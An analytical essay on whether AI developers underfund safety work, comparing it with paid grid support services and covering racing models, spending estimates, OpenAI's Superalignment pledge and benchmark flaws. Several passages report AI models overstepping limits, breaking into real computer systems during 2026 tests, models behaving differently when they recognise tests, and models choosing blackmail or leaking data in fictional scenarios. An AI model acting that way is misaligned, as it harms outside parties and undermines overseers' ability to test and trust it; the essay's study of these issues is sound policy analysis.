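| What the companies take into account | Share of computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the danger they add, and the prize for speed | 50% | 75% |
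| All of the danger they add, and the prize for speed | 3.1% | 33% |
| A third of the danger they add, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the prize first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If the companies already count all the danger they add, removing the prize closes only the remaining 39 percent. On average, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap. Gan repeats the calculation for a scenario in which racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe. There, the prize accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, or 44 percent on average. Whether the prize or the uncounted danger matters more therefore depends on how dangerous AI is.

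The two causes reinforce each other. A racing company accepts another month's delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added up) by at least 0.083, whereas under the common rule a cut of 0.0025 is enough. Of the 0.083, 0.0025 reflects the cost of waiting for income, 0.005 arises because the company ignores two thirds of the danger, and 0.075 comes from the prize.

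These numbers come from assumptions, not measurements of the AI industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest at 0.075 because that value produces the assumed speed. In the scenarios where the probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no contest is needed to explain that speed. The useful result is that ignoring harm to the others and competing for a prize each do much more damage when the other is present.

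*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some evidence from human participants. It links their unsafe choices to their position in the race, their opponents' behaviour and what happened in the first round. This supports the idea that competitors who are behind take more chances, but the race was short and the central findings came from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. Because participants risked only their own results, the experiment does not show how competitors treat harm to outsiders.

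#### Companies whose leaders care about safety

A developer's leaders may value safety for its own sake. If one of the four firms in the spending example treated the whole $100 billion loss as its own, total safety spending would rise to $9 billion. That firm would pay all of it, because the other three would no longer gain enough to contribute. In a race, it would then have $9 billion less for capability research than its rivals might have.

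Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves fairly little. If one of three companies cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one the rule would bring if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic that rivals will follow a good example. In Gan's calculations, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and they may even speed up if the prize is smaller.

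Companies have kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report also notes that nobody carries out standardized external audits of developers' own safety frameworks. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and external audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects it to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

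### Could outside money speed up the race?

A developer will do some safety work even without outside funding, to protect its brand and avoid lawsuits. If a charity or government pays for the same work, the developer can spend less on it and use the savings elsewhere. If the savings go to capability research, the outside money slightly speeds up the race between developers without improving safety.

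In the spending example, suppose a fund contributes $1 billion. The four firms still want a total of only $1.2 billion, so they cut their own spending to $0.2 billion. The expected loss does not change, and the firms can spend the $1 billion they save however they like. If the fund contributes $5 billion, the firms stop spending and the total rises by $3.8 billion. Tsoy found the same crowding out among client companies, which did less safety training whenever the provider did more.

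The example treats all safety work as interchangeable, which it isn't in practice. A fund that pays to test whether chatbots give bad advice probably replaces money that companies would have spent, because customers already reward that work. A fund for research on models' concealed aims, or for warnings that reach every developer, is less likely to replace company spending.

Where the savings would go is also uncertain. A company that can easily raise capital may already have funded every capability project it thinks worthwhile, so the money could go to shareholders. Computing power is scarcer than capital. Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, products and customers. If outsiders took over some of its safety work, Anthropic could shift the freed chips to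 capability research. It could equally use them to serve customers, whose demand has historically exceeded its supply, and that would not directly speed up the race.

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe argue that preventing small, visible accidents may do harm, because such accidents persuade governments to act. Relying on this is risky because the accidents may not stay small and governments may not respond well. Even if both assumptions hold, the accidents still harm people.

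Even safety work that nobody would otherwise have done may lead companies to move faster. In Gan's racing model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept their share of capability research at 50 percent. But they raise it to 61 percent because each month of delay prevents less harm, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the cases Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

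Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion, that faster safety progress makes it easier for firms to agree to keep pace with it, because they can then grow quickly without taking risks. The conclusions differ because their firms can treat the state of safety research as a limit on how far to go, whereas Gan's companies weigh each month of delay against the prize. In both models better safety research reduces the danger, but outside funding would achieve more if developers had first agreed not to move faster than that research.

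## How much is spent on AI safety, and is it too little?

Nobody has a reliable total for spending on AI safety. The best public figure for any one developer is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing power during one week in mid-July 2026. Evidence about other companies is weaker, and governments and charities seem to spend far less. A small share could still be enough. Safety work is underfunded if another dollar of it would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, but the harm prevented is even harder to measure than the spending.

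### Why there is no total

Companies do not agree on what counts as safety spending. Suppose a developer with a budget of $1 billion spends $20 million testing whether its models could help someone build weapons, $30 million investigating misuse, and $100 million training models to follow instructions faithfully. It could truthfully report a safety share of 2, 5 or 15 percent, depending on whether it counts only the first item, the first two, or all three.

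The overlap between safety and capability research affects policy as well as how safety spending is counted. Gan modelled a regulator that must set the share a developer devotes to safety before knowing how safety research works. Learning whether safety research also speeds up capability research helped the regulator more than learning whether safety research was productive.

Accounting rules require listed companies to report their research and development spending, but not how much of it goes to safety. Even a company willing to disclose the safety share may not know it. Gan reports that Anthropic told investors it plans its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

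Some of the cost of safety is lost sales, which don't appear in any safety budget. Anthropic also told investors that it had delayed releases and limited early access to some models so that safety measures could keep pace. The sales it lost are like the energy sales a power plant loses when it holds capacity in reserve for the grid.

### What developers spend

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has broken down the 2025 expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai.

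| | Anthropic, full year | Minimax, first nine months | Z.ai, first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for running models | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and other costs | 30% | 43% | 38% |

The Chinese figures come from documents the two companies published when they listed their shares. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative, because it worked them out from press reports of the company's projections. The revenue figure, at least, has held up fairly well, since Epoch AI assumed $4.5 billion for 2025 and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) gives nearly $4.6 billion.

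None of these categories covers safety alone, and safety work probably falls into all of them. Tests use research computing, filters run alongside customers' requests, and investigators are paid salaries. The breakdown shows how large the business is, but not what share of the spending goes to safety.

#### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Research led by AI systems used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how developers divide their computing power, how much of their research is now done by AI, and how well they oversee AI agents.

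Gan notes that the estimate depends on best-effort labels. It covers only one week, which may be unusual, since testing presumably rises before a launch. It leaves out salaries and probably the filters that check customers' conversations. The company also chose its own definition of safety, although it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor the measurements.

If the 6 percent held throughout the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's safety work used roughly $300 million to $450 million of computing power, or about 2 to 3 percent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for the quarter. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for that quarter, which includes that July week. The estimate assumes that between half and three quarters of this spending went to research, but the actual share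 is uncertain. Gan cites estimates for OpenAI of about three quarters in 2024 and about half in 2025, and calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's quarterly computing costs rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, so its spending on computing for safety would have quadrupled even if the percentage stayed the same. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the company has agreed to future computing and infrastructure leases worth $417 billion, so 1% of that capacity is worth about $4 billion.

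Anthropic can afford to spend more on safety. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. Its customers want more computing power than it sells them, and Gan infers from this that it values using chips for research more than the revenue they could earn. The share of chips that goes to safety is therefore due more to management's choices than to a shortage of income.

#### Counting people and papers

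Safety appears to be a small part of these companies by headcount. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Olson compared investment in such roles to a "rounding error" beside spending on making systems more powerful.

Counts of AI safety workers depend on job titles, so an engineer who spends half the week on safeguards may count as one safety worker or none. Headcounts are also becoming a poorer guide to effort as AI systems take over more of the research, because a small team with a lot of computing power may do more than a large team without it.

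Safety's share of published research rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic, according to *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026). The paper covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, all published by the end of 2025. A language model used each title to classify the work as safety, capabilities or something else.

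The analysis counts a short post the same as a year-long project. It also mixes front-page announcements with an index of papers, so the levels can't be compared between companies. Anthropic's safety research may have held steady while its product teams began to publish more. Secrecy could also bias the results, since companies have good commercial reasons to withhold capability research and fewer to withhold safety research.

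#### Grading the results

Another approach is to judge what companies do with their money. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and survey answers gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers plans and research for preventing a catastrophe from highly advanced AI. In that area, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F.

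The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is hard to explain by differences in bookkeeping. But the grades are averages of expert opinion, and the reviewers chose their own weights. Four of the companies did not answer the survey, so some low grades may partly reflect missing answers. The institute also has its own position, and called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models.

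Low grades do not show that more money would help, because companies could fix some of the problems the reviewers raised without a larger budget. For example, the reviewers criticised four companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause, and wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its safety advisers.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety funding. It pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team would do the work.

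The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised amount.

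Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, safety's share of its computing power could have fallen sharply, because the pledge covered 20 percent of the computing power the company had in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing spending triples every year. At that rate, 20 percent of the 2023 level would be less than 1 percent of the 2026 level.

OpenAI also published no accounts of how much the team received, and nobody outside the company could fine or sue it for falling short of the pledge. Spain's power stations at least had a legal duty to control voltage, although nobody penalised them for neglecting it.

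### Governments and charities

Budgets outside the companies are small by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported funding of about £66 million (around $90 million) a year in 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work. Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year.

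Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major charitable funder of AI safety, offered about $40 million for technical research in early 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with just over $10 million from four developers and several philanthropists.

These four sums come to about $150 million, but they cover different years and some of the grants last longer than a year, so the total shows only the order of magnitude. By the rough estimate above, Anthropic's safety work alone uses computing power worth that much in four to seven weeks. Outsiders can still do things a company can't credibly do for itself, such as checking its claims, but they have little money to repeat its research.

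This could change because the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion in October 2025 to health research and "AI resilience". It didn't say how it would divide the money or when it would spend it. Even a tenth of the total would be more than 16 times the four sums combined. But the foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends partly on the company's success.

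### What would be enough?

The share of spending that goes to safety cannot show whether safety is underfunded. Frequency services were a small part of Australia's electricity costs, yet buying more of one of them did little good. Some researchers have called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, more than five times Anthropic's 6 percent. The one-third target is a judgment about priorities, not a measurement of what the money would achieve.

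#### Jones's calculation

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) starts from what people already pay to avoid dying. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. The response to Covid-19 gives some support to such large numbers, since the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

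If *s* is the best share of income to spend on reducing the risk, then

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, *η* is the percentage by which that risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With *η* at 0.01, *δ* at 1 percent and *V* at 180, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent. Jones regards these inputs as cautious and concludes that society should probably spend at least 1.8 percent of GDP.

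The fuller model allows for diminishing returns. If people spend *x*, the risk becomes

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*) *δ*₀ + *φ* *δ*₀ e^(−*αx*)

where *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the part that money can remove, and *α* measures how well spending works. In the baseline, extinction has a 1 percent chance of happening, ten years from now. Money could remove half of this risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. People count only their own lives, not those of future generations. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

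| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 5 years instead of 10 | 16.9% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| People care modestly about future generations | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), also concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year could be justified in most of its scenarios.

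#### A problem with the units

The draft's percentages appear too high for its own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of income. According to the formula, that would lower the risk from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. Jones values a life ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth about 0.4 years of income, a quarter of what it costs.

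The draft seems to measure the value of life in years of income but spending in ten-year periods, which makes the spending look a tenth as costly as it is. If the cost is counted in all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. The 15.8 percent figure then applies to a risk of 10 percent, and the 8.3 percent figure to a risk of 5 percent.

Those higher risks are plausible by the field's standards. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But such estimates are guesses, and they may cover a much longer period than ten years. The case for spending several percent of GDP therefore depends on accepting a risk well above Jones's 1 percent, or on spending reducing the risk more effectively than Jones assumes.

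#### The next billion dollars

Under the same way of valuing lives, at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. An extra $1 billion of safety work would therefore be worth the cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by 3 in 10 million. A smaller reduction would be enough if the work also prevented smaller disasters or if the calculation included people in other countries.

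In Jones's baseline, the first billion lowers the risk by only about 1 in 10 million, which is too little to justify spending it. If the risk were 5 percent and everything else stayed the same, the reduction would be about 6 in 10 million, enough to justify the spending. Current spending is so small compared with GDP that the effect of the next few billion matters much more than the effect of a trillion. But Jones's formula derives the effect of small sums from an assumption about what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve. If some cheap and useful work remains undone, the next billion could lower the risk far more than the formula implies.

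Gan is much more optimistic about what extra safety work can achieve. In the scenario with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, the probability falls to 58 percent if safety's share of computing power rises from 5 to almost 15 percent, with the increase taken from customers. It falls to 51 percent if the extra computing power is used early, with the same loss to customers. If the probability starts at 25 percent, early use lowers it to 14 percent.

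If extra safety work reduced risk by that much, current spending would be far too low. But Gan chose a value for the productivity of safety research to match another group's judgment of how much a pause would help, rather than measuring it. Returns also diminish quickly in the model, where doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

On this evidence, anyone who puts the risk of extinction at several percent, and thinks money can remove a reasonable part of it, should conclude that society spends too little. Someone who puts the risk at a tenth of a percent could reasonably disagree, at least about research aimed at preventing extinction. Developers alone could not meet the higher spending targets. One such target, one percent of American GDP, is about $290 billion, more than four times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

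### Would money have prevented the 2026 testing incidents?

In 2026, AI models that were supposed to attack simulated targets broke into real computer systems. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

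A lack of money was probably not the reason the test environment was connected to the internet. Checking that the environment is isolated costs very little for a company with more than $100 billion in cash. A larger budget might have paid for a second team to check the set-up, but only if managers had thought to use it that way. A rule requiring someone independent to confirm the isolation before any such test starts would have addressed the fault more directly.

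More money could have made matters worse, because the incidents happened during tests of dangerous abilities, which are themselves safety work. If one test environment in a thousand has an unnoticed connection, a company that doubles its testing without improving its checks should expect twice as many incidents. Public funding does not remove the danger, since testers working for the British government reported a separate incident.

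The models' behaviour was a separate failure. Anthropic judged it misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to conceal their actions. A more cautious model might have stopped despite the faulty set-up. Making models reliably cautious is a research problem, so funding is more likely to help there, but nobody can promise a result by a particular date.

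The incidents are therefore weak evidence of underfunding. The evidence would be stronger if testers had asked for better isolation and managers had refused because of the cost or the delay. If a well-staffed team made a mistake, the remedy is a better procedure, which the company could pay for out of its existing budget.

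## Where does the comparison with the grid fail?

AI safety work and grid support services are most alike in their incentives, since part of the harm from doing too little of either falls on other people. The comparison is weaker on remedies, because grid operators can measure what they buy, estimate how much they need and replace a supplier who fails them, and nobody can yet do all of that for AI safety.

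The argument's fourth claim is that frontier AI resembles a grid in the ways that lead firms to provide too little safety work or grid support. A difference in incentives would undermine that claim. A difference in measurement, supply or control would not affect it, but would weaken the conclusion, because an arrangement that works on a grid might not work for AI.

### No single reading

A single meter anywhere on a grid can measure its frequency, so the operator knows within seconds of a failure whether the response it paid for has arrived.

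AI developers rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, ranked the models in similar orders, but benchmarks of the same safety quality, such as refusing harmful requests, often produced rankings with little in common.

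A funder that paid by the score could also end up paying for nothing. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a benchmark that asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. In 52.7 percent of the records, they are. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7 percent of the time. The benchmark's main score combines those two rates:

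2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but the flaw is in the scoring rule, so newer models would not fix it.

Grids don't have a single measure that covers everything either. Voltage differs from place to place, and Pollitt and Anaya describe many ancillary services as poorly defined products. Operators therefore buy several narrow services. A fund for AI safety could do the same, for example by paying evaluators to check whether a model helps with one class of weapon. The lack of a common measure is a serious objection to paying developers for being "safer", but a much weaker objection to paying for specified work.

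### Calculating the quantity

Grid operators can calculate how much reserve to buy because they work from a list of failures the grid must survive. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on operations research and AI, notes that reliability standards specify these "credible contingencies" and the limits operators must respect.

Nobody has such a list for AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that regulators in established fields usually know what kinds of harm to look for and have statistical models of how often they happen and how bad they are. With frontier AI, some relevant events may be ones nobody has thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI developers' thresholds with British nuclear regulation, which uses limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant each year. The developers' thresholds usually describe what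 a model can do instead of how likely it is to cause harm.

The difficulty also affects proposed remedies. In the scenario behind Gan's 75 percent probability of catastrophe, the probability falls to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. But both figures are judgments, and the cap would work only if the assessors could estimate the risk.

Grid operators often find out how much of a service to buy by trial and error. When Australia's operator raised its purchases of frequency regulation from 130 MW to more than 220 MW in 2019, it could see from the grid's frequency that this was not helping much. An AI fund that bought the wrong work might not find out for years.

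Still, uncertainty about the right amount doesn't justify spending nothing, or keeping to what companies spend now. Cities pay for fire brigades without knowing how many fires there will be. If a rule requires a set list of tests for every new frontier model, the number of models determines how much testing to buy. Research has no such guide, so any particular budget, such as 10 percent of computing power, would be largely a political choice.

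### Failures that seldom happen

Small disturbances test a grid's frequency control every day. A plant that fails to respond one time in ten has a 96 percent chance of failing at least once in 30 disturbances, so an operator monitoring it will soon notice.

Catastrophic AI failures would give no such feedback. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is either 1 percent or 5 percent a year. The chance of ten years without one is about 90 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which figure was right, or about whether a safety fund had achieved anything.

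Small AI failures do happen. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), based on a release from the California governor's office, reports dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. These incidents test how well developers contain their models, notice trouble and warn the people affected.

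It is unclear how much an AI model's small failures reveal about larger ones. On the grid, a small dip in frequency follows the same equation as a large one, but a model that behaves well in minor matters might not when it has more power or more to gain.

Restart after a blackout is a closer parallel than frequency control. An operator may pay a restart plant for decades without ever needing it, and has to rely on drills to check that it works. Drills are less reliable for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models have become more likely to recognise tests and to behave differently in them. A plant's owner may tune up a turbine before an inspection, but the turbine runs the same way whether or not it is being tested.

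The rarity of failures is thus another reason not to pay by results. It doesn't rule out paying people to be ready and to practise, which is how grids fund the ability to restart after a blackout.

### Access to the model

If a hydroelectric plant charges too much for 10 MW of reserve, the grid operator can buy it from a battery instead. A fund that wanted to make Claude safer in training could buy that work only from Anthropic. Safety work on a particular model often requires its weights (the numbers it learns in training), its training data or records of how customers use it. Bengio and colleagues write that leading companies also have internal models more capable than any that outsiders can use.

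A sole supplier can overcharge. It can also take funding for work it would have done anyway, and outsiders would have trouble proving it.

Grids have met this problem with voltage support, which has few possible suppliers because it has to come from nearby plants. To get it, Britain's grid operator buys reactive power at a fixed price. The operator also ran an auction, but by 2019 the auction no longer attracted any usable offers, according to Pollitt and Anaya. With so few possible suppliers, a regulated price or a duty to provide the service may work better than a market.

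A government could also require developers to give outside testers access to their models, and could pay for the testing separately. Several testers could then compete to examine the same model. The United States took a small step in this direction in June 2026, when an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

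Some safety work needs no special access, because researchers can study models whose weights are public, and the methods they develop may work on other models. But for work on the most capable models, a rule granting access has to come before funding, because money is of little use to testers who cannot examine the model.

### Safety and capability together

Safety and capability are often joint products, meaning that the same work produces both. A developer may therefore do such work for commercial reasons alone. Of the differences from the grid, this one most weakens the argument's second claim, that firms provide too little safety work.

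Suppose a project to make a model follow instructions more faithfully costs $10 million. It would bring the developer $8 million in extra sales and save outsiders $6 million in harm. The project is worth doing, but the developer would lose $2 million on it. A fund could get it done by contributing slightly more than $2 million. If the fund paid the full $10 million, the developer would gain $8 million with no added benefit to safety. If the extra sales were worth $12 million, the developer would need no help. Only the developer has a good idea of what the sales are worth, and it has reason to understate the amount.

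Tests don't fully separate the two products either. Desai and colleagues found that a popular test of social bias ranks models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Developers often report no other bias test when they release a commercial model, so a developer could seem to have reduced bias when it had mainly improved reasoning.

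Greater capability can also make a model more dangerous. In Wang and colleagues' sample, models that knew more were better at customer-service tasks, but were also more likely to choose blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of chemistry knowledge, which can make a model a good tutor but can also help someone cause harm. If safety is measured by the harm a model is able to do, GPT-2 may look safer than GPT-5 simply because it cannot design a weapon.

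Safety sometimes reduces usefulness. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. This tradeoff is the closest AI equivalent of a power plant giving up energy sales to hold reserve. The grid argument applies best here, because a developer that accepts more mistaken refusals to protect outsiders loses customers.

Joint production occurs on the grid as well as in AI. Heavy generators used to supply inertia free along with energy, so it needed no outside money until it ran short. After its last coal plant closed, South Australia dealt with falling inertia by having three synchronous condensers built for A$180 million, or perhaps A$10 million a year. Pollitt and Anaya doubt that setting up a market would have been worthwhile for such a narrow need.

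Some AI safety work already needs separate effort. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, found that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated. Training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general progress would predict. A fund would do best to look for such work and leave instruction-following to the market. A quota for safety spending would also require deciding which work counts as safety, though developers might find it harder to relabel capability research if they had to publish what they counted.

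### No system operator

A grid's system operator can tell a power plant to change its output and can disconnect it, but no public body has comparable authority over AI models.

The American government has moved some way towards licensing AI models, but it has not said clearly how far. The June order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a copy of a CNBC report, described the administration as deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC, however, that the administration did not approve private companies' releases. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement licensing in all but name. The government had not published the framework, so it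 was unclear even which models it covered.

Others have proposed giving government explicit powers over AI. In July 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. They cited an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. California's recommendations of November 2026 would let the state order an emergency shutdown, require independent testing and limit how far companies use AI to design its own successors.

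For funding, though, the power to shut down a model matters less than the grid operator's administrative jobs: deciding what to buy, collecting the money and checking that suppliers deliver. An AI safety fund would need someone to do these jobs, and someone with the power to make developers contribute, or they would free ride. It would not need to control models from second to second, because most safety work takes weeks or months. Incident response is the exception, because a standby team that finds a dangerous model can only ask the developer to withdraw it, unless the law gives someone the power to require it.

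A central buyer of safety work can lead developers to treat safety as the buyer's job. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) warns that collective responsibility must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers. On a grid, a plant owner who sells reserve to the operator is still responsible for keeping the plant safe.

### Borders

Every plant on a grid has a physical connection, so the operator knows which plants are members. Customers in many countries use AI models, and anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights are public. The developer can't recall those copies or monitor their use. A national fund might also leave out foreign developers, and companies could move to a country that charged them nothing.

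Large grids also cross borders and run into similar trouble. Continental Europe's grid connects 25 countries. From mid-January 2018, Kosovo used more electricity than it generated, and Serbia, which had a legal duty to balance Kosovo's grid, did not make up the difference. The shortfall reached 113 gigawatt-hours, according to the Australian Energy Council's *In Search of Lost Time*, and it lowered the frequency in every connected country. Clocks that keep time by counting the current's cycles fell about six minutes behind (Meyer, 2018, *How a Mysterious Case of ‘Missing Energy’ Caused Europe’s Clocks to Run …*). Six minutes over seven weeks corresponds to an average frequency of about 49.996 hertz, slightly below the standard 50.

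The problem returned that July. ANSA's *Again delays for Europe clocks due to Serbia-Kosovo dispute* (2018) reported that a compensation programme started automatically once the clocks were 60 seconds out. The political dispute was still unresolved, and the association of grid operators raised the possibility of sanctions. Cross-border cooperation was therefore imperfect but good enough to keep the grid running.

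The reply works only in part, because other countries could replace the missing energy, and a gigawatt-hour from France is as good as one from Serbia. But a careful AI developer in one country can't cancel out a dangerous model that somebody releases in another. Research can still help across borders, since a method that works in London also works in Beijing if people there choose to use it. This is a reason to spend a national fund first on knowledge that other countries can use and on defences against models from anywhere, and only then on the conduct of domestic firms.

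### A market that nobody designed

Governments designed today's power markets when they broke up the old electricity companies, and they had to decide what the operator would buy and who would pay. The AI market developed without such a plan. A 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the research group Resources for the Future, describes the attitude of most federal policymakers as "let it rip". Adding a service to a power market usually means changing existing rules, while a compulsory AI fund would probably need a new law.

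AI lacks a designed market like the grid's mostly because it is a younger industry. Electricity also started with few rules. *The Old AI*, an essay on the early electricity industry, recounts how fatal accidents alarmed the public and led to safety regulation, even though electric companies went to court to stop it. The lack of a designed market makes a fund for AI safety work harder to set up, but it doesn't affect whether one would be useful.

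A deliberately designed system can also work badly. Pollitt and Anaya argue that some electricity reforms force operators to buy services they could provide more efficiently themselves. A government could make the same mistake by separating safety work from AI developers, particularly when the work depends on knowing the model well.

### Which safety work fits?

The differences matter much more for some kinds of safety work than for others. The table separates research on making a particular model safe from research on methods that anyone can use, because the two raise different problems.

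| Safety work | Who can do it | Closest grid arrangement | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Outside evaluators with access | Paid trials of restart plants | Good |
| Standby incident response | Developers and a shared team | Reserve paid for being available | Good |
| Monitoring | Mainly the developer | A duty with metering | Partial |
| Making a model safe in training | The developer | An unpaid connection duty | Partial |
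| General safety research | Anyone with the skills and enough computing power | None | Poor |

Independent testing fits the comparison because a buyer can specify it. A contract can name the model, the danger, the methods and the deadline. It can also set the details that affect the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to Bengio and colleagues, these details include the make-up of the team, the number of rounds and the tools available. The buyer should pay the same whatever the testers find. There is a good case for a separate buyer even if developers have plenty of money, because a tester that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to go easy on that developer's models.

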